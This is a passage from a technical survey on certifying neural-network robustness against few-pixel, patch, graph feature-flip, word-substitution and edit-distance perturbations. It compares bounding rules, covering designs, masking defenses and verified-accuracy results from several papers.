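The exact rule, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen state for any box of valid values, also covers colour images. An attacker who changes a colour pixel can change all three of its values, so the verifier adds the worst contributions of the three channels before it ranks the pixels. Suppose one pixel has channel contributions of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, and another has −0.9, 0 and −0.1. The first pixel is worse because its total is −1.2 and the other's is −1.0, even though the second has the lowest single contribution. Ranking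 the six values separately and taking the three lowest would give −1.8, which changing one pixel cannot produce.

### The convex hull of the l-0 ball

The l-0 ball is not convex, because the average of two images that each differ from the original in one pixel usually differs from it in two. A linear function has the same minimum over a set and its convex hull, so the rule above is also exact for the hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive the hull's shape.

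They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the distance to the limit in that direction. A pixel that rises from 0.5 to 0.75 has moved halfway to 1, so its scaled distance is 0.5. For a colour pixel, they use the largest scaled distance among its channels. They prove that the convex hull contains exactly the valid images whose scaled distances add up to at most t.

In the three-feature example, the image (0.25, 0.75, 0.05) changes two features, each by half of the available distance, so it lies in the hull for t = 1. It is the average of (0, 0.5, 0.05) and (0.5, 1, 0.05), which each change one feature.

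Every image in the l-0 ball satisfies the condition, since at most t of its pixels have a nonzero scaled distance and none exceeds 1. The harder part is showing that the condition admits nothing outside the hull. For this, it is enough to show that every corner of the set is in the l-0 ball. Suppose a corner had a pixel that had moved only part of the way to its limit. If the scaled distances added up to less than t, that pixel could move slightly in either direction without leaving the set. If they added up to exactly t, a whole number, some other pixel must also have moved part of the way, and one pixel's scaled distance could rise slightly while the other's fell by the same amount, or the reverse. In both cases the point is the midpoint of two other points in the set, so it is not a corner. Every corner therefore moves at most t pixels, each to its limit, and belongs to the l-0 ball.

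The hull is the intersection of the box of valid images and a polytope that limits only the sum of the scaled distances, much like an l-1 ball with a different scale for each pixel and direction. Without the box, the worst change uses the entire budget on one pixel, so the verifier adds t times the lowest contribution. The table compares the results for the example.

| Set | Amount added to 1.0 | Lower bound |
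|---|---|---|
| l-0 ball, t = 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| l-0 ball or its hull, t = 2 | −1.5 − 1 | −1.5 |
| Whole box | −1.5 − 1 − 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Polytope, t = 2 | 2 × (−1.5) | −2.0 |

The polytope reaches −2.0 by raising the second feature to 1.5, far outside the valid range.

The polytope can be a poor substitute for the hull, even though the two have almost the same volume when there are many pixels. A linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner, and for t = 2, the corners that stick out of the box reach twice as far as the valid range allows. These corners are very thin. With k pixels, the part outside the box is k/2^k of the polytope's volume, or about 0.002% for 20 pixels.

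This difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. In a small network from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, a hidden neuron computes 2x1 − 3x2 + 7x3. The input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and at most two of its entries may change, each to any value from −1 to 1. The neuron's lower bound is −10.6 with the exact rule, −12 with the whole box and −19.15 with the polytope. At the output, the exact rule gives a lower bound of 0.05, which proves the property. The box gives −1, so it fails to prove the property, as does the polytope.

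They also compared the methods on image classifiers. For each k up to 200, they sampled 500 random sets of k pixels and allowed up to t of the k pixels to change. The exact rule never verified fewer sets than the box did. For t above 4, the polytope did worse than the box, even though the polytope's volume is far smaller at large k.

### Why one linear bound fails even for a single pixel

The exact rule removes the error in the last step, but the bound is often still too loose to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the rule to GPUPoly, a verifier that computes linear bounds on a GPU, and let any one pixel change. For each network, they used a slower exact verifier to count how many of the first 100 test images were robust.

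| Network | Classified correctly | Truly robust, t = 1 | Verified by one linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×200_PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST ConvSmallPGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST ConvMedPGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmallPGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

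The separate intervals for hidden neurons loosened the bounds for l-2 balls, and they can also cause failures like these. Different neurons have different worst pixels, so the box of pre-activations allows for many changed pixels at once.

A version of the ReLU sum from the previous section shows how large the loss can be. Let n features start at 0 and range from −1 to 1, and let

f(x) = −ReLU(x1) − … − ReLU(xn).

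If only one feature may change, the true minimum of f is −1. Any feature could be the one that changes, so the verifier has to relax all n ReLUs. Using the upper line for each ReLU gives f(x) ≥ −0.5(x1 + … + xn) − n/2. The exact rule then gives this lower bound a minimum of −0.5 − n/2, which is −392.5 for n = 784. Since f never falls below −1 on the hull of the l-0 ball either, replacing the ball with its hull does not cause this gap.

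For t = 1, the polytope lies inside the box, so the simplex relaxation from the previous section fits the hull exactly and gives −1 here. For larger t, the relaxation fits only the polytope. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that it does not currently support the intersection with a box.

Training can also make a single bound sufficient, though with some loss of accuracy. Chiang and colleagues trained networks on bounds that use their first-layer rule followed by IBP. A fully connected MNIST network reached a verified accuracy of 90.8% for four changed pixels and 86.8% for ten. On CIFAR-10, verified accuracy was 31.2% and 25.6%, and the networks classified only 42.2% and 37.0% of unchanged images correctly. Convolutional networks did worse. With 3 × 3 windows in the first layer, verified accuracy on MNIST for four pixels was 75.9%. Each first-layer neuron then has only nine input pixels, so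 changing four of them can change a large share of its input, and the bound is computed as if this could happen to every neuron at once.

### Covering sets in CoVerD

For networks without such training, the verifier has to divide the l-0 ball into smaller parts. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVerD, which does this without checking every set of t pixels.

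If the network's answer stays the same whatever values a particular set of 30 pixels takes, it also stays the same when only four of those pixels change. One box with 30 free pixels therefore covers 27,405 sets of four. To cover every change of up to t pixels, the verifier needs a collection of these larger sets, called blocks, in which any t pixels of the image appear together in at least one block. Proving that all the blocks are safe proves that the whole l-0 ball is safe.

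With seven pixels and t = 2, for example, seven blocks of three are enough:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block. This arrangement is the Fano plane, the smallest projective geometry, in which each block is a line.

CoVerD checks the blocks in three steps:

1. It gives GPUPoly a box in which the pixels of the block range from 0 to 1 and all the others stay fixed.
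2. If GPUPoly fails to verify a block, CoVerD covers it with smaller blocks and tries those.
3. If a block of only t pixels still fails, CoVerD runs an exact solver on it, which either proves the block safe or finds a harmful image.

Since the last step is exact, CoVerD always gives the right answer if it has enough time.

Very efficient coverings from projective geometry exist only for certain numbers of pixels, and 784 is not one of them. CoVerD takes a covering for a larger number of points, picks 784 of the points at random to represent the pixels, and deletes the rest from every block. If four of the remaining pixels shared a block before the deletion, they still do. The blocks now differ in size, but Shapira and colleagues prove that if the original covering has v′ points in blocks of size k′, the average size is 784k′/v′ whichever points remain. CoVerD can therefore predict the running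 time of a covering without constructing it.

The best block size is a compromise between the number of blocks and the share that GPUPoly can verify. For one MNIST image and t = 4, CoVerD compared a covering of 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels with one of 292,561 blocks averaging 34. GPUPoly verified 66% of the larger blocks sampled and 94% of the smaller ones. Each attempt took about 16 or 17 milliseconds at either size, but the larger blocks would have needed many more refinements, so CoVerD chose the smaller ones. The full proof took 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs and 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, compared with the 16 billion calls needed to check every set of four pixels separately.

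CoVerD uses more efficient coverings than its predecessor, Calzone, and verified robust images 2.8 times as fast for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. It also verified some images for t = 6 within 42 minutes. On a harder group of tests with t = 5 or 6, it finished 73% of cases within the five-hour limit.

The original CoVerD uses a box for each block, which lets all 34 pixels change at once, although at most four may. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replace the box with an l-0 ball on the same pixels and concretize with the exact rule. GPUPoly can then verify larger blocks, so CoVerD needs fewer of them, and each GPUPoly call takes about as long as before. At the largest t tested for each network, the change made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. On three images for the MNIST network ConvSmall with t = 5, the original version reached the five-hour limit every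 time, while the new one finished in 1.2 to 2.5 hours. The new version was sometimes slower, but only when both finished within minutes.

### Patches

A patch attack also changes a limited number of pixels, but they must lie together in one region, usually a square. The attacker picks the region's position and can set the pixels inside it to any valid values. A p × p patch has (m − p + 1)² possible positions on an m × m image, or 576 for a 5 × 5 patch on an MNIST image. Each position gives one box, and the perturbation set is the union of these boxes.

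For a fixed linear bound, the union rule reduces concretization to a search over patch positions. The verifier computes the contribution c_i of each pixel, sums the contributions in each patch-sized window, and adds the lowest sum to the bound's value at x0. Running totals give all the window sums in time proportional to the number of pixels, regardless of patch size. Suppose the three features in the example are pixels in a row and a patch covers two adjacent pixels. The window sums are −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and −1.5 − 0.3 = −1.8, so the lower bound is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The patch set lies inside the l-0 ball with t = p², so the minimum of the same linear bound over the patch set is never lower than its minimum over the ball.

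This method takes one backward pass for the margin, but the linear bound must hold for every patch position. As in the few-pixel case, the lines bounding each ReLU must allow for a patch near that neuron, so the relaxation includes the effects of patches in many places at once.

The alternative is to compute new bounds for each patch position. When the position is fixed, the rest of the image is constant, and so are many neurons. In a first layer with 3 × 3 windows, a 5 × 5 patch can affect only the 7 × 7 block of outputs around it. In the ReLU sum above, a one-pixel patch at a known position leaves a single ReLU to relax, and the bound at every position is −1, the true minimum. For n = 784, the shared relaxation gives −392.5, but verifying each position separately takes 784 runs.

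A verifier can also group neighbouring positions. A 9 × 9 box contains the 5 × 5 patches at 25 positions, so 36 such boxes cover all 784 positions on a 32 × 32 image. Each box is harder to verify because it has 81 free pixels, compared with 25 for a single patch. Choosing the block size in CoVerD involves the same trade-off.

### Training with interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues verified each patch position separately, using IBP to make each run fast. For each position, they set the range of every pixel inside the patch to [0, 1], kept the other pixels fixed, and passed the ranges through the network. They then took the lowest margin over all positions. They presented this as the first certified defense against patches.

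Their motivation was that two existing defenses, which try to detect and remove patches before classification, failed against a better attack. One of them, Local Gradient Smoothing, kept accuracy on ImageNet photographs at 78% under a standard attack with a patch covering 2% of the image. When the attack accounted for the smoothing step, accuracy fell to 14%.

IBP is loose on ordinary networks, so Chiang and colleagues trained theirs to have good interval bounds. The table compares them with undefended networks.

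| Dataset and patch | Undefended: clean / attacked | IBP-trained: clean / attacked | IBP-trained: verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 98.4% / 80.1% | 98.5% / 93.9% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 98.5% / 3.3% | 92.9% / 66.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 66.3% / 25.4% | 48.6% / 45.2% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 66.5% / 0.4% | 33.9% / 29.1% | 24.9% |

The trained networks' verified accuracy is only two to four percentage points below their accuracy under attack, so loose bounds can explain little of the remaining weakness. The main loss on CIFAR-10 is in ordinary accuracy, which training for 5 × 5 patches roughly halved.

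Training on every position is slow, because each image needs hundreds of interval passes at every step. Chiang and colleagues tried three shortcuts:

- Random training uses a few randomly chosen positions per image.
- Guided training uses a second network to predict the margin at each position, then picks positions that are likely to be the worst.
- Bound pooling starts with every position but merges the ranges from neighbouring positions after an early layer.

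For a given architecture, all three reduced verified accuracy. On MNIST with 5 × 5 patches, verified accuracy averaged 60.4% over three small architectures with all positions, 53.1% with ten guided positions and 49.6% with ten random ones. On a four-layer network, pooling saved less time and lost more accuracy than using ten random positions. Merging 4 × 4 groups of positions cut the training time from 16.3 to 10.2 hours, but verified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3%. Ten random positions reached 50.4% in 0.6 hours.

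The shortcuts helped more with larger networks. Training the largest CIFAR-10 network on all positions would have taken about 15 days, but training it on 20 random or guided positions took less than a day. Its verified accuracy reached 51.9% for 2 × 2 patches and 30.3% for 5 × 5 patches, higher than for any of the smaller networks. The shortcuts affect only training, so the verifier still checks every position to certify an image.

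A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it. Other shapes must be checked separately. When the 25 pixels formed a line instead of a square, verified accuracy fell from 30.3% to 29.0% for the CIFAR-10 network trained on 5 × 5 squares, and from 59.7% to 32.4% for the corresponding MNIST network.

Chiang and colleagues expected that their method would not scale to ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* (2021) also describes that method as scaling poorly in training time and to large models, and takes a different approach.

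### Masking defenses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on certified patch robustness mostly hides parts of the image instead of bounding the network. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them. It classifies an image as follows:

1. Run the classifier with each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the label stays the same every time, return it.
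3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to give the correct label on the clean image under every pair of masks. This guarantees a correct output on an attacked image. When one mask hides the patch, the patch has no effect, so the label is correct whatever the second mask is. If the label under some other mask is wrong, adding the hiding mask corrects it, so step 2 never returns a wrong label. If the majority label is wrong, the label under the hiding mask differs from it and passes the test in step 2, so the correct label is returned.

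This proof does not use a relaxation and works for any classifier, regardless of size. But it applies to the whole masking procedure, not the classifier on its own, and it succeeds only if the classifier can recognize images with two regions missing.

Traffic signs show how much this condition matters. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. The smaller of the two networks misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was near the border, but 50% to 59% when it was over the center, because it could hide the symbol or the digits there. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

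Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defense's own masks, with extra emphasis on the center. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters. With the defense running, accuracy on clean images remained above 93%. They used 2,000 test images and trained each network once. With 36 masks, a certificate takes 666 runs of the classifier.

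*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by using a single round of masks that covers every patch position k times. It reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-10. But its decision rule appears to have a gap. When the labels disagree, the rule returns a class that appears exactly k times, assuming that these are the k masks hiding the patch. A patch that fools the classifier under exactly k of the other masks would also give a wrong class k votes, so the certified figures are less secure than PatchCleanser's.

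Other recent work changes the guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the k highest scores. This weaker guarantee still held for 29.9% to 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96. PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its true label, which a deployed system does not have. *MRCert* (2026) instead certifies images that may already contain a patch.

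### Feature flips on graphs

Limits on the number of changes also apply outside images, and one input set can combine several limits. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) studies networks that classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of nearby nodes. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, and a binary feature can record whether a certain word appears in it. An attacker can flip features from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 at the target node and its neighbours. The perturbation set allows at most q flips at any node and at most Q in total.

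Flipping a feature from 0 to 1 adds its coefficient to the linear bound, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts the coefficient. The verifier computes how much each flip would lower the bound, keeps the q largest decreases at each node, and adds up the Q largest of those across all nodes. Suppose q = 1 and Q = 2, and the possible decreases are 5 and 4 at one node and 3 and 1 at another. The verifier adds 5 and 3, for a total decrease of 8, because using 5 and 4 would require two flips at the same node.

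The rule is exact because any permitted attack can replace its flips at a node with the same number of flips that have the largest decreases there, without making the total decrease smaller. The combined list contains at most q flips from each node, so any Q of them stay within both budgets.

Zügner and Günnemann derive the same value from duality, with one multiplier ρ for the total budget and one multiplier η for each node. For any nonnegative multipliers, the decrease is at most

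Qρ + q(sum of the η) + (sum of what remains of each decrease after subtracting ρ and its node's η, if positive).

In the example, setting ρ = 3, η = 2 at the first node and η = 0 at the second gives 6 + 2 + 0 = 8. These multipliers work like the β for a linear constraint in the section on general rules. As before, sorting finds the best values without a general optimizer.

The derivation lets features take any value between 0 and 1 and limits the total change instead of the number of flips. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this does not lower the minimum of the relaxed problem, because there is always a worst-case solution made up of whole flips. The corners of the l-0 hull have a similar property. The remaining looseness comes from the network. The two-budget rule gives the tightest possible pre-activation bounds in the first hidden layer, but later layers use IBP.

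In the experiments, the local budget was 1% of the features, or about 29 words per paper in the Cora-ML citation network and 5 in PubMed. The worst flips for the linear bound also served as an attack. A positive lower bound proved that a node was robust, and a change in the real network's answer under these flips proved that it was not. Some nodes fell into neither group. Normally trained networks had few certified nodes, but training on the bounds raised the number up to fourfold with little loss of accuracy. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) later applied polyhedra, sets described by linear inequalities, to the same kind of network and derived guarantees for all the nodes of a graph together.

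## Word substitutions and embedding perturbations

A text classifier looks up each word's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table and concatenates the embeddings, so a sentence of n words becomes an input with nd features. Replacing a word replaces its d features with another row of the table. The points between the two rows do not correspond to any text, so an attacker who edits the text can reach only a discrete set of inputs.

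The perturbation set depends on which replacements count as harmless. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) start from each word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. They discard neighbours that lie beyond a certain distance or make the sentence much less likely under a language model. Xu and colleagues reuse these lists and add a budget δ, so their perturbation set contains every sentence that differs from the original in at most δ words, with each new word taken from the list for its position.

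The set is finite but can be very large. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 596,001 permitted versions for δ = 3. Without a budget, the film reviews in the IMDB dataset have a median of 10^31 versions, according to Jia and colleagues.

Giving all synonyms the same vector would make every replacement harmless, but synonyms form long chains, so it would also merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

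### The dynamic program

Let e(w) be the vector of word w, and let a_t be the part of the coefficient vector that multiplies the word at position t. The linear lower bound is then

b + a_1·e(w_1) + … + a_n·e(w_n),

so each word makes its own contribution. At each position, the verifier computes the contribution of the original word and of every word on its list. It keeps the original contribution and the lowest one from the list, which is the best replacement for the attacker.

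The verifier still has to choose which words to change. Xu and colleagues do this in Theorem 2 with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let g(i, j) be the lowest possible sum of b and the contributions of the first i words when exactly j of those words have changed.

1. Start with g(0, 0) = b. With no changes, g(i, 0) is b plus the first i original contributions.
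2. For j ≥ 1, word i either stays or changes. If it stays, the value is g(i − 1, j) plus its original contribution. If it changes, the value is g(i − 1, j − 1) plus its best replacement. Set g(i, j) to the lower of the two, ignoring impossible cases such as two changes in one word.
3. The lower number is the smallest of g(n, 0), g(n, 1), …, g(n, δ).

Suppose a sentence has three words with original contributions 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The best replacements contribute −0.2, 0.0 and −0.1, and b = 0. The program fills in this table:

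| Words processed | No changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.4 | −0.2 | – | – |
| First two words | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | – |
| All three words | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

For example, there are two ways to reach the third row with one change. Keeping the third word gives −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, and changing it gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the entry is the smaller value, 0.4. The lower bounds for budgets of 1, 2 and 3 replacements are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.3. If these are bounds on the margin, they prove that the classifier is robust to one replacement, but they do not prove that it is robust to two.

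Step 3 takes the smallest value over every possible number of changes because the lists do not contain the original words. If every synonym of a word raises the bound, an attacker does better by leaving that word unchanged.

For the 20-word sentence, the program computes 180 dot products (one for each original word and each synonym) and fills in a table with about 60 entries for changed words, instead of listing all 596,001 sentences.

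### Adding up the largest drops

For this set, sorting gives the same answer. Changing a word lowers the bound by the word's original contribution minus the smallest contribution among its replacements, whatever happens to the other words. The verifier therefore subtracts the δ largest drops, skipping any that are negative. In the example, the drops are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, so the bound falls from 1.1 to 0.4 with one change allowed, −0.2 with two and −0.3 with three. The rule for few-pixel changes is the same, except that each pixel has a range of values instead of a list of vectors.

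The shortcut works because the positions are independent and each replacement uses one unit of the budget. Suppose an attacker may not change two neighbouring words, and the drops are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. Starting with the largest drop rules out the other two words and gives a total of 0.7, but changing the first and third words gives 0.9. A dynamic program finds the better choice if it also records whether the previous word changed. It can also handle replacements that use different whole numbers of units, by counting units used instead of words changed.

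A small table can fail when the dependencies are more complicated. Jia and colleagues built on an earlier attack in which the permitted synonyms depended on the already altered sentence, so one replacement could allow or forbid others. They instead define every list of synonyms relative to the original sentence, which makes the positions independent.

### A box around each word's synonyms

IBP requires a lower and an upper bound for every feature, so it cannot use a list of separate points. Jia and colleagues therefore enclose the vectors of each word and its synonyms in the smallest possible box.

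Suppose a word has vector (1, 1) and its two synonyms have vectors (3, 2) and (2, 3). The box runs from 1 to 3 in both features. With coefficients (−1, 1), the three words contribute 0, −1 and 1, so the lowest is −1. The minimum over the box is −2, at the corner (3, 1), which combines the first feature of one synonym with the second feature of the original word and matches none of the three words.

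In its last step, a verifier with a linear bound can compute each synonym's contribution directly, so it does not need the box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen suggest extending their few-pixel rule to text with one box per word. This keeps the budget, but in the example it would give a drop of 2 when the true drop is 1.

Jia and colleagues pass each word's vector through a trainable layer before computing the box, so training can move synonyms into a more box-like arrangement. Without this layer, or with the box computed before it, they could not train a convolutional network to a verified accuracy above 52.2% on IMDB development data.

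With the layer, verified accuracy on IMDB reached 74.2%, even though every word could change at once. Accuracy was 75.0% under an attack that searched for harmful combinations of synonyms, so the bound was nearly tight for this network. With normal training, the same architecture had 0.1% verified accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under attack. Robust training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%.

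### A simplex around the sentence

Boxes also discard the budget on how many words can change. Any word might change, so every word needs a box, and together the boxes let all the words change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* keeps some of the budget by using a simplex around the whole sentence.

For δ = 1, the corners of the simplex are the original sentence and every sentence with one replacement. The simplex is then the convex hull of the permitted set, so the last step stays exact. For larger δ, the method stretches the simplex away from the original sentence by a factor of δ. The stretched simplex contains every permitted sentence, because a sentence with δ changes is the average of the δ stretched corners for those changes.

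The stretched corners do not correspond to real sentences. For δ = 3, replacing (1, 1) with (3, 2) becomes a move to (7, 4), three times as far from the original word as the synonym is. Like the polytope for few-pixel changes, the simplex subtracts δ times the largest drop instead of the δ largest drops. In the three-word example, the lower numbers are:

| Budget | Exact set | Stretched simplex | No limit on changes |
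|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

At budget 3, the simplex gives a worse bound than ignoring the budget altogether.

Whether the simplex helps IBP depends on the first layer. Suppose a neuron reads ten words, each of which can lower its value by 1. Separate boxes allow a drop of 10, while the simplex for δ = 3 allows a drop of 3. If each neuron reads only one word, the box allows a drop of 1 and the simplex still allows 3. The simplex method therefore suits convolutional networks, whose first layer combines neighbouring words. Xu and colleagues point out that it is worse than ignoring the budget on a Transformer whose first layer processes each word separately. (Transformers are the architecture behind most modern language models.)

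The original experiments used shallow convolutional networks, some of which read individual characters. On SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, an attacker could make up to three typing errors by hitting neighbouring keys. No test sentence had more than 1,436,026 permitted versions, so the experimenters could check them all. A network trained on adversarial examples classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under a standard attack, but the exhaustive check showed that only 25.8% were robust to every permitted change. The attack missed, for example, a change from "seen" to "sern". Compared with adversarial training, training on the simplex bounds raised the robust share to 73.1% but lowered accuracy on unchanged sentences from 79.0% to 74.2%.

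The choice of embedding matters here too. With vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, the simplex was smaller and IBP verified more sentences.

### A norm ball around an embedding

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, use a norm ball around the vector of each changed word. If P is the set of positions that may change, the lower number is

a·x0 + b − ε(sum of ‖a_t‖_q over the positions t in P),

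where x0 holds the original word vectors. The norms add up because the positions vary independently.

Most points in such a ball do not correspond to words. The ball is also defined by distance, not meaning, so it can contain an unrelated word and leave out a synonym slightly further away. In the two-synonym example, an l-2 ball must have radius √5 to reach both synonyms. The lowest contribution over that ball is −√10, or about −3.16, compared with −2 over the box and −1 over the real words.

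Transformers are difficult to bound for another reason. In a self-attention layer, the output at each position is a weighted average over all positions, and the weights themselves depend on the words. The verifier therefore has to bound products of two changing numbers. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is never negative, which gives the linear lower bound

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

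A similar argument gives an upper bound. Shi and colleagues apply these bounds in a forward pass, starting at the input and writing each neuron's bounds directly as linear functions of the changed word vectors. They use backward passes for the other layers. On small Yelp models, this combination gave an average l-2 radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for backward passes alone.

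They compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest real word that changed the classifier's answer. The table gives l-2 results for one changed word. Each figure is the smallest over all positions in a sentence, averaged over ten sentences.

| Dataset and layers | IBP radius | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.00014 | 0.384 | 0.695 |
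| Yelp, 3 layers | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 | 0.826 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.00024 | 0.418 | 0.560 |
| SST, 3 layers | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.169 | 0.497 |

The gap between the last two columns may come partly from points in the ball that are not words, as well as from loose relaxations. Such a point may change the answer at a shorter distance than any real word does, and a valid certificate for the ball has to stop before it. But from one layer to three, the certified radius fell sharply while the distance to the nearest harmful word stayed about the same, so much of the extra gap probably comes from the relaxations.

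### Verified accuracy on SST-2 in 2020

Xu and colleagues tested their dynamic program on SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels. They used a one-layer Transformer and inputs of at most 32 tokens. The results were:

| Training and verification | No changes | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Normal training, forward bounds | 82.0% | 60.6% | 40.5% | 35.0% |
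| Normal training, forward plus backward | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| IBP training | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| IBP plus backward, trained for δ = 6 | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Backward bounds throughout, trained for δ = 1 | 79.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 73.9% |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the others are verified accuracy.

The IBP figures are the same for every budget from 1 to 6 because IBP gives every word a box, even for δ = 1. The stretched simplex does not help this Transformer, so Xu and colleagues used IBP without a budget.

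Linear bounds let the dynamic program apply the budget in the last step. With forward plus backward bounds, it can also apply the budget when computing the ranges of hidden neurons. For the normally trained Transformer, this raised verified accuracy from 0.6% to 65.0% at budget 1.

A normally trained LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, classified 84.9% of unchanged sentences correctly, but forward plus backward bounds verified none of the sentences, even at budget 1.

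Training on the bounds made a much larger difference at high budgets. For the Transformer, it raised verified accuracy at budget 6 from 38.7% to 77.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The LSTM reached 76.6% at every budget. These figures barely change with the budget because the last training epochs used only IBP, which trained the networks to handle changes to any number of words.

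The last row of the table shows a Transformer that Xu and colleagues trained for only one replacement, using backward bounds to the end. Its verified accuracy does fall as the budget grows, but at budget 1 it was no more robust than the networks trained for unlimited changes. Its accuracy on unchanged sentences was less than one percentage point higher. Training with the correct budget therefore helped little on these short sentences.

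All these networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT, a much deeper Transformer, because the intervals grew exponentially with depth.

### Insertions and deletions

Synonym lists do not cover attacks that add or remove text. Inserting one character moves every later character to a new position, where different coefficients apply. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other.

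A linear bound could still handle these edits in the last step. If the verifier pads every text to the same length, a dynamic program can find the bound's exact minimum by tracking how many edits it has used and how far the remaining text has shifted. The hidden layers are the problem, because if any character may appear at any position, a box around the possible vectors at each position contains every text of that length. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, note that this makes verification impossible even for replacements alone.

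Their method, LipsLev, avoids boxes and linear bounds. It calculates how much a single edit can change the margin of a convolutional classifier:

1. An inserted or deleted character changes the input by the length of its vector, and a replacement changes it by the distance between two vectors. The largest of these values is the most that one edit can do.
2. In a convolutional layer with a window of q characters, each input vector affects q outputs. The layer can therefore magnify the change by at most the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices. ReLU does not magnify it further.
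3. The classifier adds up the outputs over all positions and computes the margin from the total. This multiplies the change by at most the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

Multiplying these factors gives G, and k edits can lower the margin by at most kG. If the margin is 2.7 and G = 1, the classifier is safe against two edits. As with the Lipschitz bound for images, the check takes only one run of the network.

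Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with G limited to 1 and tested them on four datasets. They trained with three norms, and the table shows results for the norm with the highest verified accuracy at distance 2. The number in brackets is accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Unchanged text | LipsLev, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 38.8% (62.2%) | 29.1% | 13.9% (46.5%) |
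| SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% (45.3%) | 19.0% | 1.8% (26.1%) |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% (92.0%) | 91.3% | 75.3% (79.3%) |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 28.7% (61.2%) | 47.3% | 6.8% (52.2%) |

For one edit, checking every possible edited text gives the exact answer. On AG-News, this exhaustive check found 62.1% of texts robust, far more than LipsLev verified, but it took 29 seconds per text compared with 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. The IBP method was no faster than the exhaustive check because it also had to run the first layers on every edited text. For two edits, the exhaustive check was too slow and the IBP method did not apply, so LipsLev was the only one of the three to give a result.

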